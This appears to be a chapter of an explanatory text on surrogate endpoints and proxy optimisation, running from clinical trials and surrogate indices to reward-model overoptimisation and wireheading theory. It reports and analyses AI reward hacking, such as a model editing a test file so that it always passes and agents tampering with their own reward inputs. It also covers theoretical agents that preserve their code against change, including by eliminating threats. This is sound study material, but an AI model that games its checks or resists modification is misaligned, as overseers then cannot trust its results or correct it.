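Prentice published his definition of a surrogate in April 1989, the month the board stopped encainide and flecainide. He required that a valid test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true endpoint. To make this usable, he stated a condition on death rates. Let $x$ be the treatment, $S(t)$ the history of the surrogate up to time $t$, and $\lambda_T$ the rate of death at time $t$ among patients still being followed. The condition is

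$$\lambda_T(t;\, S(t),\, x) = \lambda_T(t;\, S(t)).$$

Patients with the same surrogate history must have the same death rate whichever treatment they received. For an outcome $Y$, a treatment $x$ and a surrogate $S$ measured once, this condition is $P(Y \mid S, x) = P(Y \mid S)$. The surrogate must also predict the endpoint, and the effects of changes in the surrogate on the average risk must not cancel out.

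The criterion rules out any effect of the drug on death that bypasses the surrogate, so a marker can satisfy it for one treatment and fail it for another. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Tumour shrinkage fails the criterion if one of the treatments has life-threatening side effects.

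His example of breast cancer screening shows how hard the criterion is to meet. Researchers wanted to use diagnoses of "advanced" cancer instead of deaths. The category must be broad enough that cancers outside it carry very little risk, or screening could affect deaths among women outside it. But it also must be narrow enough that women inside it have the same death rate whether or not they were screened. A broad category makes this difficult, because screening finds some of its cancers earlier than others.

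CAST's drugs violated the criterion. Under Prentice's condition, the death rate with a drug is

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{drug}) = \sum_s P(\text{death} \mid s)\,P(s \mid \text{drug}),$$

where $s$ is the number of premature beats. The drugs moved patients towards low values of $s$. If patients with fewer beats have a lower risk, as the earlier studies had found, deaths should have fallen, but they more than doubled.

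Researchers can check Prentice's criterion directly only with data on treatment, surrogate and outcome for the same patients. Even then, they have to show that the treatment has no remaining effect on the outcome after accounting for the surrogate, and a small trial can easily miss a real effect. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (2024), a set of guidelines for trial protocols, calls Prentice's criteria important as a concept but of limited use in practice.

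### The surrogate paradox

In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. Suppose a trial gives 1,000 patients a drug and another 1,000 a placebo, with these invented results:

| | Placebo: patients | Placebo: deaths | Drug: patients | Drug: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few premature beats | 200 | 10 (5%) | 900 | 135 (15%) |
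| Many premature beats | 800 | 120 (15%) | 100 | 25 (25%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 130 (13%) | 1,000 | 160 (16%) |

Among both treated and untreated patients, those with few beats are ten percentage points less likely to die. The drug raises the proportion of patients with few beats from 20% to 90%. A researcher who knew only the death rates of untreated patients would expect the drug to reduce deaths from 130 to 60. Deaths instead rise to 160, because the drug also adds ten percentage points to everyone's risk by another path.

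VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, observes that the surrogate paradox can occur even when the surrogate and the outcome are strongly correlated. Proof that the surrogate affects the outcome doesn't exclude it either, as *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out. The paradox can occur even if the drug affects survival only through the marker. Suppose a drug improves a marker in 80 of every 100 patients and worsens it in the other 20. The marker has no effect on the survival of the 80, and 72 of them survive with or without the drug. All of the other 20 survive if their marker stays good, but only half do if it worsens. On average, the drug improves the marker and improving the marker helps survival. But 92 patients survive without the drug and only 82 with it, because the patients whose marker improves are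 not the ones whose survival depends on it.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together exclude the paradox:

1. Within each treatment group, patients with a better surrogate have outcomes at least as good.
2. For every level of the surrogate, the treatment does not reduce the proportion of patients who exceed it.
3. Among patients with the same surrogate value, those who received the treatment do at least as well as those who didn't.

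Both invented drugs meet the first two conditions and fail the last. In the table, for example, 15% of patients with few beats die on the drug, compared with 5% on placebo. Data on heartbeats alone would not show this difference. Statisticians are still working on how to carry such conditions from old trials to new ones. In 2025, Hsiao and colleagues studied how the risk of the paradox changes when the assumptions connecting two studies are partly wrong, according to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026).

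### Surrogates that have held up

Fleming and Powers consider a surrogate endpoint validated if there is evidence, often from randomised trials, that large effects on it reliably predict important effects on how patients feel, function or survive. Blood pressure meets this standard for several classes of drugs that lower it. These classes work in different ways and are unlikely to share the same side effects, so if they all lower blood pressure and prevent strokes, the drop in pressure most likely explains the drop in strokes. Researchers could learn this only from trials that recorded strokes as well as blood pressure.

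HIV viral load, the amount of virus in a patient's blood, is another surrogate, but Fleming and Powers rank it one level lower, saying that large and lasting reductions are "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit" in some treatment settings. It is a much better guide than the CD4 count, which measures a type of immune cell. Among pregnant women with HIV, a low CD4 count is strongly correlated with passing the virus to the child. Fleming and Powers argue that raising the count late in pregnancy with a drug such as interleukin-2 would not protect the child, because viral load influences both the count and the risk of transmission. They recommend measuring viral load over pregnancy, birth and breastfeeding, but would prefer to count infected infants.

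A correlation between a surrogate and survival is easier to find among patients than across trials. Cancer patients whose tumours shrink usually live longer than those whose tumours don't, but the shrinkage may only identify patients who were stronger to begin with. *Trial-level* surrogacy is more useful. To measure it, researchers collect many trials that recorded both endpoints and check whether the treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on survival. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (2022) reports that candidate surrogates in cancer usually meet the patient-level standard but less often meet the trial-level one. It explains that this gap can arise without any special biology, through direct effects of the treatment, confounding factors such as the patient's general health, or doctors changing the treatment when they see the surrogate change.

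The US Food and Drug Administration can grant *accelerated approval* on the basis of a surrogate that researchers have not validated but consider reasonably likely to predict benefit, such as tumour-based measures in some cancers. Such an approval is therefore weak evidence that a drug extends life. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* (2025) says that, for full validation, regulators want clinical trials to show that a treatment's effect on the surrogate fully captures its effect on the outcome. These trials are especially difficult to run for rare diseases because there are few patients to enrol, although a surrogate would save the most effort there.

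Evidence about deaths may not apply to patients unlike those studied. CAST showed that two drugs, including flecainide, were dangerous for people with a previous heart attack and frequent premature beats, but it didn't show how flecainide affects survival in everyone else. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) accepts the warning for CAST's patients but criticizes doctors for extending it to many other heart conditions without direct evidence.

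### Combining several short-term measures

Economists have a similar problem with slow outcomes. A job-training programme might affect earnings for decades, but governments have to decide much sooner whether to continue it. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome. It uses two datasets. An experiment records the treatment $W$ and short-term measures $S$, but not the long-term outcome $Y$. A separate observational sample records $S$ and $Y$, but not $W$. Both also record background characteristics $X$, such as age.

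The observational sample provides the *surrogate index*,

$$\mu(s, x) = E[Y \mid S = s, X = x],$$

which is the average long-term outcome of people with those short-term results and that background. Researchers then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. If the treatment was assigned at random, its estimated long-term effect is

$$E[\mu(S,X) \mid W=1] - E[\mu(S,X) \mid W=0].$$

Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If each extra point in mathematics predicts a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading predicts a rate 1 percentage point higher, the estimated effect on graduation is 4 percentage points. Researchers estimate the weight of each score from the data, so they don't have to choose it.

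The method depends on three assumptions. *Unconfoundedness* means that treated and untreated people in the experiment are comparable after accounting for background, which random assignment guarantees. *Surrogacy* means that the short-term measures together satisfy Prentice's criterion. *Comparability* means that people with the same short-term results and background have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in both samples.

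The invented heart drug shows what can happen when surrogacy fails. An index estimated from untreated patients assigns a 5% risk of death to those with few beats and 15% to those with many. It predicts that the drug will reduce deaths from 13% to 6%, but the drug raises them to 16%. The error of ten percentage points equals the harm the drug does other than through the surrogate. Adding more short-term measures to the index helps if one of them records that harm. Athey and colleagues derive limits on the bias when surrogacy or comparability fails, but using those limits requires judging how badly each assumption fails.

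The method was tested on a job-training experiment in California that had followed people for nine years in four places. Riverside served as the experiment, with its long-term outcomes hidden. The index was built from the data for Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, with the record of who had received the training hidden. Employment over the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over the nine years. The standard error was also 35% smaller than with the long-term data, because the index leaves out changes in later employment that are unrelated to the short-term results.

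This was a fairly easy test because all four places were in one state and ran the same programme, and early employment is closely related to later employment. The method also did well in a business setting in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020). After the first month, effects estimated with a surrogate index were indistinguishable from effects on actual customer revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to target by raw revenue over the first one to six months produced no detectable improvement on the company's existing policy.

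Surrogacy can fail even if the short-term measures carry the whole effect of the treatment. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that an unobserved factor may influence both the short-term and the long-term outcomes. For example, people who love a video service watch more this week and keep their subscriptions longer. An index built from their records will attribute some of that loyalty to the watching. If the service starts playing the next episode automatically, everyone may watch more without liking the service any better, and the index will overestimate how many subscribers stay.

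Athey and colleagues acknowledge that surrogacy is open to question in any single application. They propose building a library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. For each kind of programme, the library would give the smallest set of short-term measures that works. Every entry would need studies that followed people until the long-term outcome was known, so the library would save time only for later programmes similar to those already tested.

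## Experiments that track proxy and target together

A medical trial that records both a surrogate and survival usually shows how they compare for only one or two treatments. Machine learning experiments can test the relationship more completely. The experimenter picks a target that a computer can score, trains a system on a proxy for it, and records both scores as the system is optimized harder for the proxy. The training procedure never receives the target score, so it can't exploit that score. The two records show how far raising the proxy also raises the target, and where it begins to lower it.

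### A gold model in place of people

The reward models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually learn from people's comparisons of pairs of replies. Measuring what people think at every stage would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They marked the reply with the higher gold score as preferred in each of 100,000 pairs. Smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels and served as the proxies.

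They raised the proxy score in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes $n$ replies to a prompt and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy score adjusts the language model itself. As their measure of pressure they used $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The gold score, measured from its starting value, followed

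$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the method and the proxy.

Both curves rise, peak and fall. The target returns to its starting value at twice the peak's distance $d$ under the best-of-n formula, and at about 2.7 times its own peak's distance under the other formula. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25 for best-of-n, the target peaks when the experimenter chooses from about 150 replies, and choosing from 24 million is no better than taking the first one.

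Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from theory. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, correctly predicted the gold scores up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

If the proxy were the gold score plus independent normal noise, the gold score would keep rising, as it did for the foundation's projects. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after length stops helping. This is plausible, but the curves alone don't rule out other explanations, such as thick-tailed noise.

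### The effect of size and data

Proxies were safer when they were larger or trained on more data. With reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, while $\beta$ shrank steadily as the proxy grew. Proxies of any size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times did not improve it.

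Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes for the language model under training, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Both models peaked at almost the same divergence, though the larger one gained less because it started from a higher score.

For the same improvement, reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance. It only stopped the policy from moving further, as ending the training early would have done. This result may depend on the training settings.

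They found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ replies. If a fraction $p$ of them are possible answers to a new prompt, the data bear on about $2pM$ candidates. Suppose the gold rewards of replies are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $N$ such replies beats the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, and a policy with a KL divergence of $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The expected gain is therefore at most

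$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

This suggests letting $K$ grow in line with $\log M$. For best-of-n, twice as many comparisons would justify choosing from roughly twice as many replies.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). The highest gold score each proxy could reach rose almost exactly linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. If that continued, raising the score by as much again as it rose between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would require about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest proxy, however, plain $\log M$ fitted just as well, and very slightly better with noisy labels, so the evidence for the square root comes mainly from the two larger proxies.

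The bound limits the gain but doesn't explain why the target falls. Aouad and colleagues use a proxy equal to the average gold reward given all the comparisons to show that a policy can come close to the bound. Maximising this proxy, which is the Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse, never lowers the expected target. A trained reward model doesn't have this guarantee. They leave tests that use human preferences, or that actually train the language model, to later work.

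### Curves with other shapes

The rise and fall also occurs in "direct alignment" methods, which train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the reference and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

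But an imperfect proxy does not always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a constant error, which leaves the ranking of replies unchanged. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that for best-of-n and similar methods, the true reward has at most one peak as pressure rises. In its analysis, the true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The paper also gives a procedure for finding the best stopping point, which requires true scores for a sample of replies.

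The location of the proxy's errors strongly affects which of these shapes appears. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows mathematically that errors among the best replies do far more damage than errors among poor ones. A proxy with errors among the best replies can look acceptable at a small KL divergence and then fail badly as the divergence grows. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested proxies that agreed with a hidden gold model on 73.6%, 85.7% and 95.2% of pairs, and notes that the most accurate one leaves little for any corrective method to fix. But ordinary pairs rarely include the extreme replies that strong optimisation would find, so average accuracy can hide errors among those replies.

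Many developers now score replies against a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same rise and decay with rubric rewards on tasks unlike those used in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a likely reason. It classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward a reply for containing something, and only 8.6% to criteria such as avoiding errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of criteria that replies met from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind, but the share fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. This decline is a mild form of what happens to omitted features, since these criteria still had a little weight.

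### Retraining the proxy

A developer can also collect new comparisons during training and use them to update the proxy. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that covering the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, each with a fresh proxy, would raise the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$, so each doubling of $k$ adds the same amount. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ don't change between stages and that the distances add up.

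Later experiments were less encouraging. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation decreased with each round, but that improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting from the original policy each time was the most reliable approach, though it limited how far the policy could improve. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy that learned only from an expert model's numerical scores had to be corrected repeatedly. Each update brought it back into line with the expert, but the policy over-optimised it again within 200 training steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was much more resistant to over-optimisation.

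### A reference that is itself a proxy

Gao and colleagues acknowledge a limitation that all the experiments with gold models share. The curves show the gap between a small model and a large one, but not the gap between the large model and what people want. People may also choose replies that only appear to meet their wishes, and a gold model trained on those choices makes the same mistake. Because the proxies and the gold model are reward models of the same general kind, the proxies may match the gold model more closely than they match people's judgments. In that case, how well the replies meet people's wishes could start to fall earlier than the curves suggest.

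A later study of RLHF provides direct evidence that gold models fail in the same way. For *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) intended to train on the large reference model to show the best possible result. They left that comparison out because training with enough optimization pressure could exploit the reference model too.

One remedy is to choose a task whose target can be measured exactly. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses number puzzles that a language model solves by writing code. The proxy is whether a test file reports success, and the true reward is whether the solution is correct, which a program can check. The model can edit the test file so that it always reports success, but the true reward then records a failure. This avoids relying on an imperfect reference, but it works only for tasks with checkable answers.

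*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) instead uses repeated human ratings of the same items to predict, before any optimisation, how much real improvement a given proxy will produce. The method covers only small departures from the original policy, so it may miss a fall in real improvement that appears with further optimisation.

### Proxies that can never mislead

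Many proxies eventually fail, so one might look for a proxy that can't. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a target *hackable* if the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the target. If the proxy and target are unhackable, raising the proxy can never lower the target.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the proxy and the true value form an unhackable pair, because no set of rooms with a higher proxy score has a lower true value. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone has a higher proxy score than cleaning the other two rooms but a lower true value.

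If the robot can act at random, even the first proxy becomes hackable. A robot that cleans the attic on half of all days has a proxy score of 0.5 and a true value of 0.5, while one that cleans the kitchen every day has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy and target are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or if one of them gives every policy the same value.

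The argument is easiest for an agent that can pick a policy at random once and then follow it. Suppose the proxy and the target never disagree, and that one policy is best on both and another is worst on both. Any other policy can be placed on a scale from 0 to 1 by finding the probability $\lambda$ at which choosing the best policy, and otherwise the worst, scores the same as it does. If a policy were at 0.4 on the proxy scale and 0.6 on the target scale, the mixture at 0.5 would score higher than it on the proxy and lower on the target. Since the two never disagree, each policy must have the same place on both scales, so the two rankings are identical.

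The result still holds if we consider only policies with high proxy scores, as long as the set includes all small variations on some policy. With a finite list of policies, though, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the target. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is probably too strict. Under it, a policy that scores low on the proxy but happens to solve climate change counts as a problem for a dishwashing robot's reward, even though training would never find that policy. A hackable pair could cause harm, but we can't tell from the theorem how often it will.

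### How often the target falls, and when to stop

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimizing a proxy first raises the target and then lowers it. They used small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, where they could compute both rewards exactly. They drew two random reward functions, took one as the target, and built a series of proxies by blending in more and more of the other. The target rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That figure depends on how they generated the proxies, so it isn't an estimate for proxies that people choose carefully.

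They explain this geometrically, representing each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then along that face. If the angle between the proxy and target directions is less than 90 degrees, moving to the first face always raises the target reward, but moving along a face may later lower it.

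Suppose a robot has ten hours a day for sweeping and repairs. An hour of repairs is worth 3 and an hour of sweeping is worth 1, but the proxy scores repairs at 1 and sweeping at 2. The robot starts with two hours of each and adjusts its hours in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| Stage | Sweeping | Repairs | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| All ten hours in use | 6 | 4 | 16 | 18 |
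| End | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

While there are spare hours, work on both tasks increases. Once the hours run out, the proxy can rise only if sweeping replaces repairs, which lowers the target.

When the policy reaches a face, the proxy also begins to rise more slowly for each unit of distance. Karwowski and colleagues use this as a warning sign. If the angle between proxy and target is at most $\theta$, training should stop as soon as

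$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert,$$

where $\lVert R \rVert$ is the fastest rate at which any change of policy could raise the proxy. In the sketch the angle is 45 degrees, so the limit is 1.58. The first stretch gains 2.24 per unit and the second only 0.71, so the rule stops the robot with a target value of 18. If the designer knew that the angle was below about 18 degrees, the rule would let the robot continue, and every target that close to the proxy would indeed keep rising.

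The rule guarantees that the target never falls during training, provided the bound on the angle is correct. It prevented every fall in the experiments. But because it guards against the worst target within the angle, it often stops too soon. The robot in the sketch, for example, stops at 18 although ten hours of repairs would be worth 30. On average, the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the available reward, depending on the environment.

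If the designer underestimates the angle, the rule may give no protection. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from how the proxy was learned, or from expert judgements of the true reward. So Maier and colleagues' claim that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance holds only for a designer who knows nothing but the proxy. A designer with some information about the target can find a safe stopping point, though not necessarily the best one.

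### Correlation under a reference policy

A bound on the angle covers every possible policy, including ones no designer has thought about. Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy by a condition that is more likely to be met. The reward must be positively correlated with the target in the situations that some *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving, encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the target lower than the base policy would.

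Designers usually choose a proxy with typical behaviour in mind. In one of the study's simulations, a few automated cars help regulate traffic. The target is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. When trained on speed alone, the automated cars learned to block the motorway's entry ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved fast while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block the ramps, so the correlation under normal driving did not reveal this problem.

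The definition also leads to a guarantee. Let $Q(x)$ be the share of time that the base policy spends in situation $x$ (including the action it takes there), and $P(x)$ the share for the new policy. Their *chi-squared divergence* is $\chi^2 = \sum_x P(x)^2/Q(x) - 1$. If the correlation is $r$, and $\Delta$ stands for an improvement over the base policy in standard deviations, then

$$\Delta_{\text{target}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

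Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the proxy improves by 1.5. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the target must improve by at least 0.375. If $\chi^2$ is 9, the bound is negative, so the target may fall. The bound applies only if the new policy avoids situations that the base policy never enters.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. One difference from the usual KL penalty is that chi-squared divergence increases much more when a policy makes rare events common. In the earlier example, where a policy raised the chance of an extreme score from one in a billion to one in a hundred, the KL divergence was 0.15 and the chi-squared divergence was about 100,000.

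The other difference is that the penalty compares the situations policies reach, while the usual one compares only their choices in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step made choices close to the base policy's, but it drove patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the two comparisons are the same.

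The table shows median true rewards over five runs. The units differ between rows, and higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on choices | Chi-squared penalty on situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
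| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the true reward fell below the base policy's in all five environments, although the proxy was positively correlated with it in each. The chi-squared penalty prevented this in all five, and in the glucose simulation it came close to the −43.4 achieved by training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, it achieved little of the gain possible from training on the true reward, which reached −2.65. In RLHF, it did only slightly better than the KL penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) presents another method based on the same definition.

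These results use the best penalty strength in each case, which a designer could find only by measuring the target. The theory recommends a strength, the proxy's standard deviation multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, but calculating $r$ also requires some true scores. The designer needs these scores only for the base policy's ordinary behaviour, which is usually much easier to judge than the behaviour that optimisation will produce.

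## An agent that can change its own feedback

In the number-puzzle experiment, a language model could edit the test file that scored its answers. Similarly, an agent that can act on much of the world can often reach the sensors, wires and programs that produce its feedback. Theorists have mostly studied this problem using idealised agents with unlimited computing power. When such an agent fails, the cause is its goal or the limits of what it can know, not a lack of intelligence.

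### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical *delusion box* that sits between the environment and the agent's senses. At each step the environment produces an observation $o^e$, but the agent receives $o = d(o^e)$, where $d$ is a program that the agent chooses as part of its action. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. It represents any way an agent might alter its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its reward.

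They compared four agents modelled on AIXI, which differ only in what they maximise and how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | Reward, which arrives as part of the observation | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal seeker | Reaching a goal early, with success defined by observations | Produces the observations that count as success |
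| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge seeker | How many possible environments it has ruled out | Does not use it consistently |

Let $p$ be the reinforcement learner's probability that the box exists, and $\bar{r}$ its average reward when it doesn't use the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar{r} + (1-p)$, which assumes full reward if the box doesn't exist. The agent will therefore use the box when $p$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar{r})$, and may use it at a lower $p$. This threshold is about 67% for an average reward of 0.5 and 91% for an average of 0.9.

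The goal seeker will use the box at a much lower probability that it works, because each step of delay halves the value of success. If building a bridge would take ten steps and producing the observations of a finished one would take three, a probability above 1 in 128 is enough. The prediction seeker uses the box because it can predict a sequence it wrote itself without error, whereas it keeps making errors when predicting a complicated world.

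The knowledge seeker has no motive to use the box, because it wrote the program inside and so the output can't help it rule out environments. Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge seeker may therefore be the best basis for a generally intelligent machine. But it resists the box only because its goal is information, so a designer who wants something else, such as a bridge, gains little from it.

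An agent that uses the box may still do harm. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can change the agent's code. In their simplest case, the only alternative to the original code is a program that always sets the reward to 0. The reward then stays at 1 exactly as long as the code is intact, so the optimal reinforcement learner behaves as if its only aim were to preserve its code. It can also watch for threats, because it has altered only the reward and still observes its surroundings accurately. A goal seeker has to replace its observations, which leaves it unable to observe its surroundings, so it may look for a safe state first. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways to reach one.

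They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because not all of them have full proofs. The results also concern agents built to maximise reward, whereas software trained on reward may end up pursuing something else, as the maze with the red doors showed.

### Fix the leak or repaint the gauge

The agents that use the box all have utility functions defined on observations. Utility can instead depend on the state of the world, as it does in the expected-utility rule. In 2012 Bill Hibbard proposed *model-based utility functions*. An agent with such a function infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then computes utility from the state the model describes.

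Suppose a machine looks after a leaking water tank and sees the tank's gauge through a camera. It can try to fix the leak, which works 90% of the time, or repaint the gauge so that it always reads "full" while the tank runs dry.

| Action | Chance that the gauge reads "full" | Chance that the tank is full |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the leak | 90% | 90% |
| Repaint the gauge | 100% | 0% |

If a "full" reading earns a reward of 1, a reward maximiser chooses the action with the highest

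$$\sum_o P(o \mid h, a)\, r(o),$$

where $h$ is its history and $r(o)$ is the reward for observation $o$. It repaints the gauge. A machine with a model-based utility function applies the expected-utility rule to the state of the tank. If a full tank has a utility of 1 and an empty one 0, the repair scores 0.9 and the paint 0, so this machine fixes the leak. The two machines have the same history and the same model, so they make the same predictions about the gauge. If the repair works, they also receive the same readings afterwards, and nobody could tell from those readings which tank was full.

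Repainting the gauge would not mislead the model-based machine, because it estimates the tank's level from its whole history, which includes the painting. A gauge that reads "full" whatever happens is no evidence about the tank. More generally, under Bayes' rule an agent's present belief equals the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later, so it cannot plan to make itself more optimistic by changing its evidence.

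That reasoning assumes the machine will remember what it did. If it also erased the memory, it would later believe the tank was full. So it must judge the plan by its present model rather than by the beliefs it would have afterwards.

The model also has to describe correctly what paint does to a gauge. Hibbard replies in a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures than *wireheading*, the usual name for an agent's seizing control of its own reward. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This reply is fair for gross errors but less reassuring for small ones. Because of the optimizer's curse, a machine that compares thousands of plans will tend to pick one whose results its model overestimates.

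### Why the machine would keep its goal

An agent that can rewrite its inputs may also be able to rewrite its utility function. Let $V_u(\pi)$ be the expected utility, according to the function $u$, of following policy $\pi$ from now on. If the machine keeps $u$, it will follow $\pi_u$, the policy that maximises $V_u$. If it adopts another function $u'$, it will follow $\pi_{u'}$. Since $\pi_u$ is the best policy according to $u$,

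$$V_u(\pi_{u'}) \le V_u(\pi_u).$$

A machine that judges a change to its utility function by its present function $u$ can therefore gain nothing from the change. For example, a function that gave every state a utility of 1 would be easy to satisfy, but the tank would run dry, which scores 0 under $u$. Hibbard proved a result of this kind, that some optimal policy never modifies the utility function.

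The argument depends on several assumptions. The machine must judge the future by the function it has now. If it instead used whichever function it would have at the time, it would adopt the one that always gives 1. It must also be able to find the best policy and predict what it would do after the change. A machine with limited computing power might score higher on $u$ by pursuing a simpler goal. And the function must affect the world only through the machine's actions. If a plumber offered to fix the tank on condition that the machine replaced $u$ with a function that ignores the tank, accepting might be the best choice according to $u$.

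Even when all this holds, the inequality allows ties, so the proof shows that keeping the goal is one of the best options, not the only one. The stability is also a problem if the designers wrote the wrong function, because the machine has the same reason to keep that function as it would the right one.

### Learning which utility function is right

One response is to leave the machine uncertain about its utility function and let it learn. In 2011 Daniel Dewey defined agents of this type, known as *value learners*. As *Value learners & wireheading* summarises his rule, the agent has a probability distribution over utility functions, which it updates on its history. It considers every possible future history $h'$ and chooses the action with the highest

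$$\sum_{h'} P(h' \mid h, a) \sum_U P(U \mid h')\, U(h').$$

The agent evaluates each possible future by the utility functions it would consider likely in that future. Reward matters only as possible evidence about $U$. The agent's behavior depends heavily on $P(U \mid h')$, the rule the designer supplies to determine what counts as evidence.

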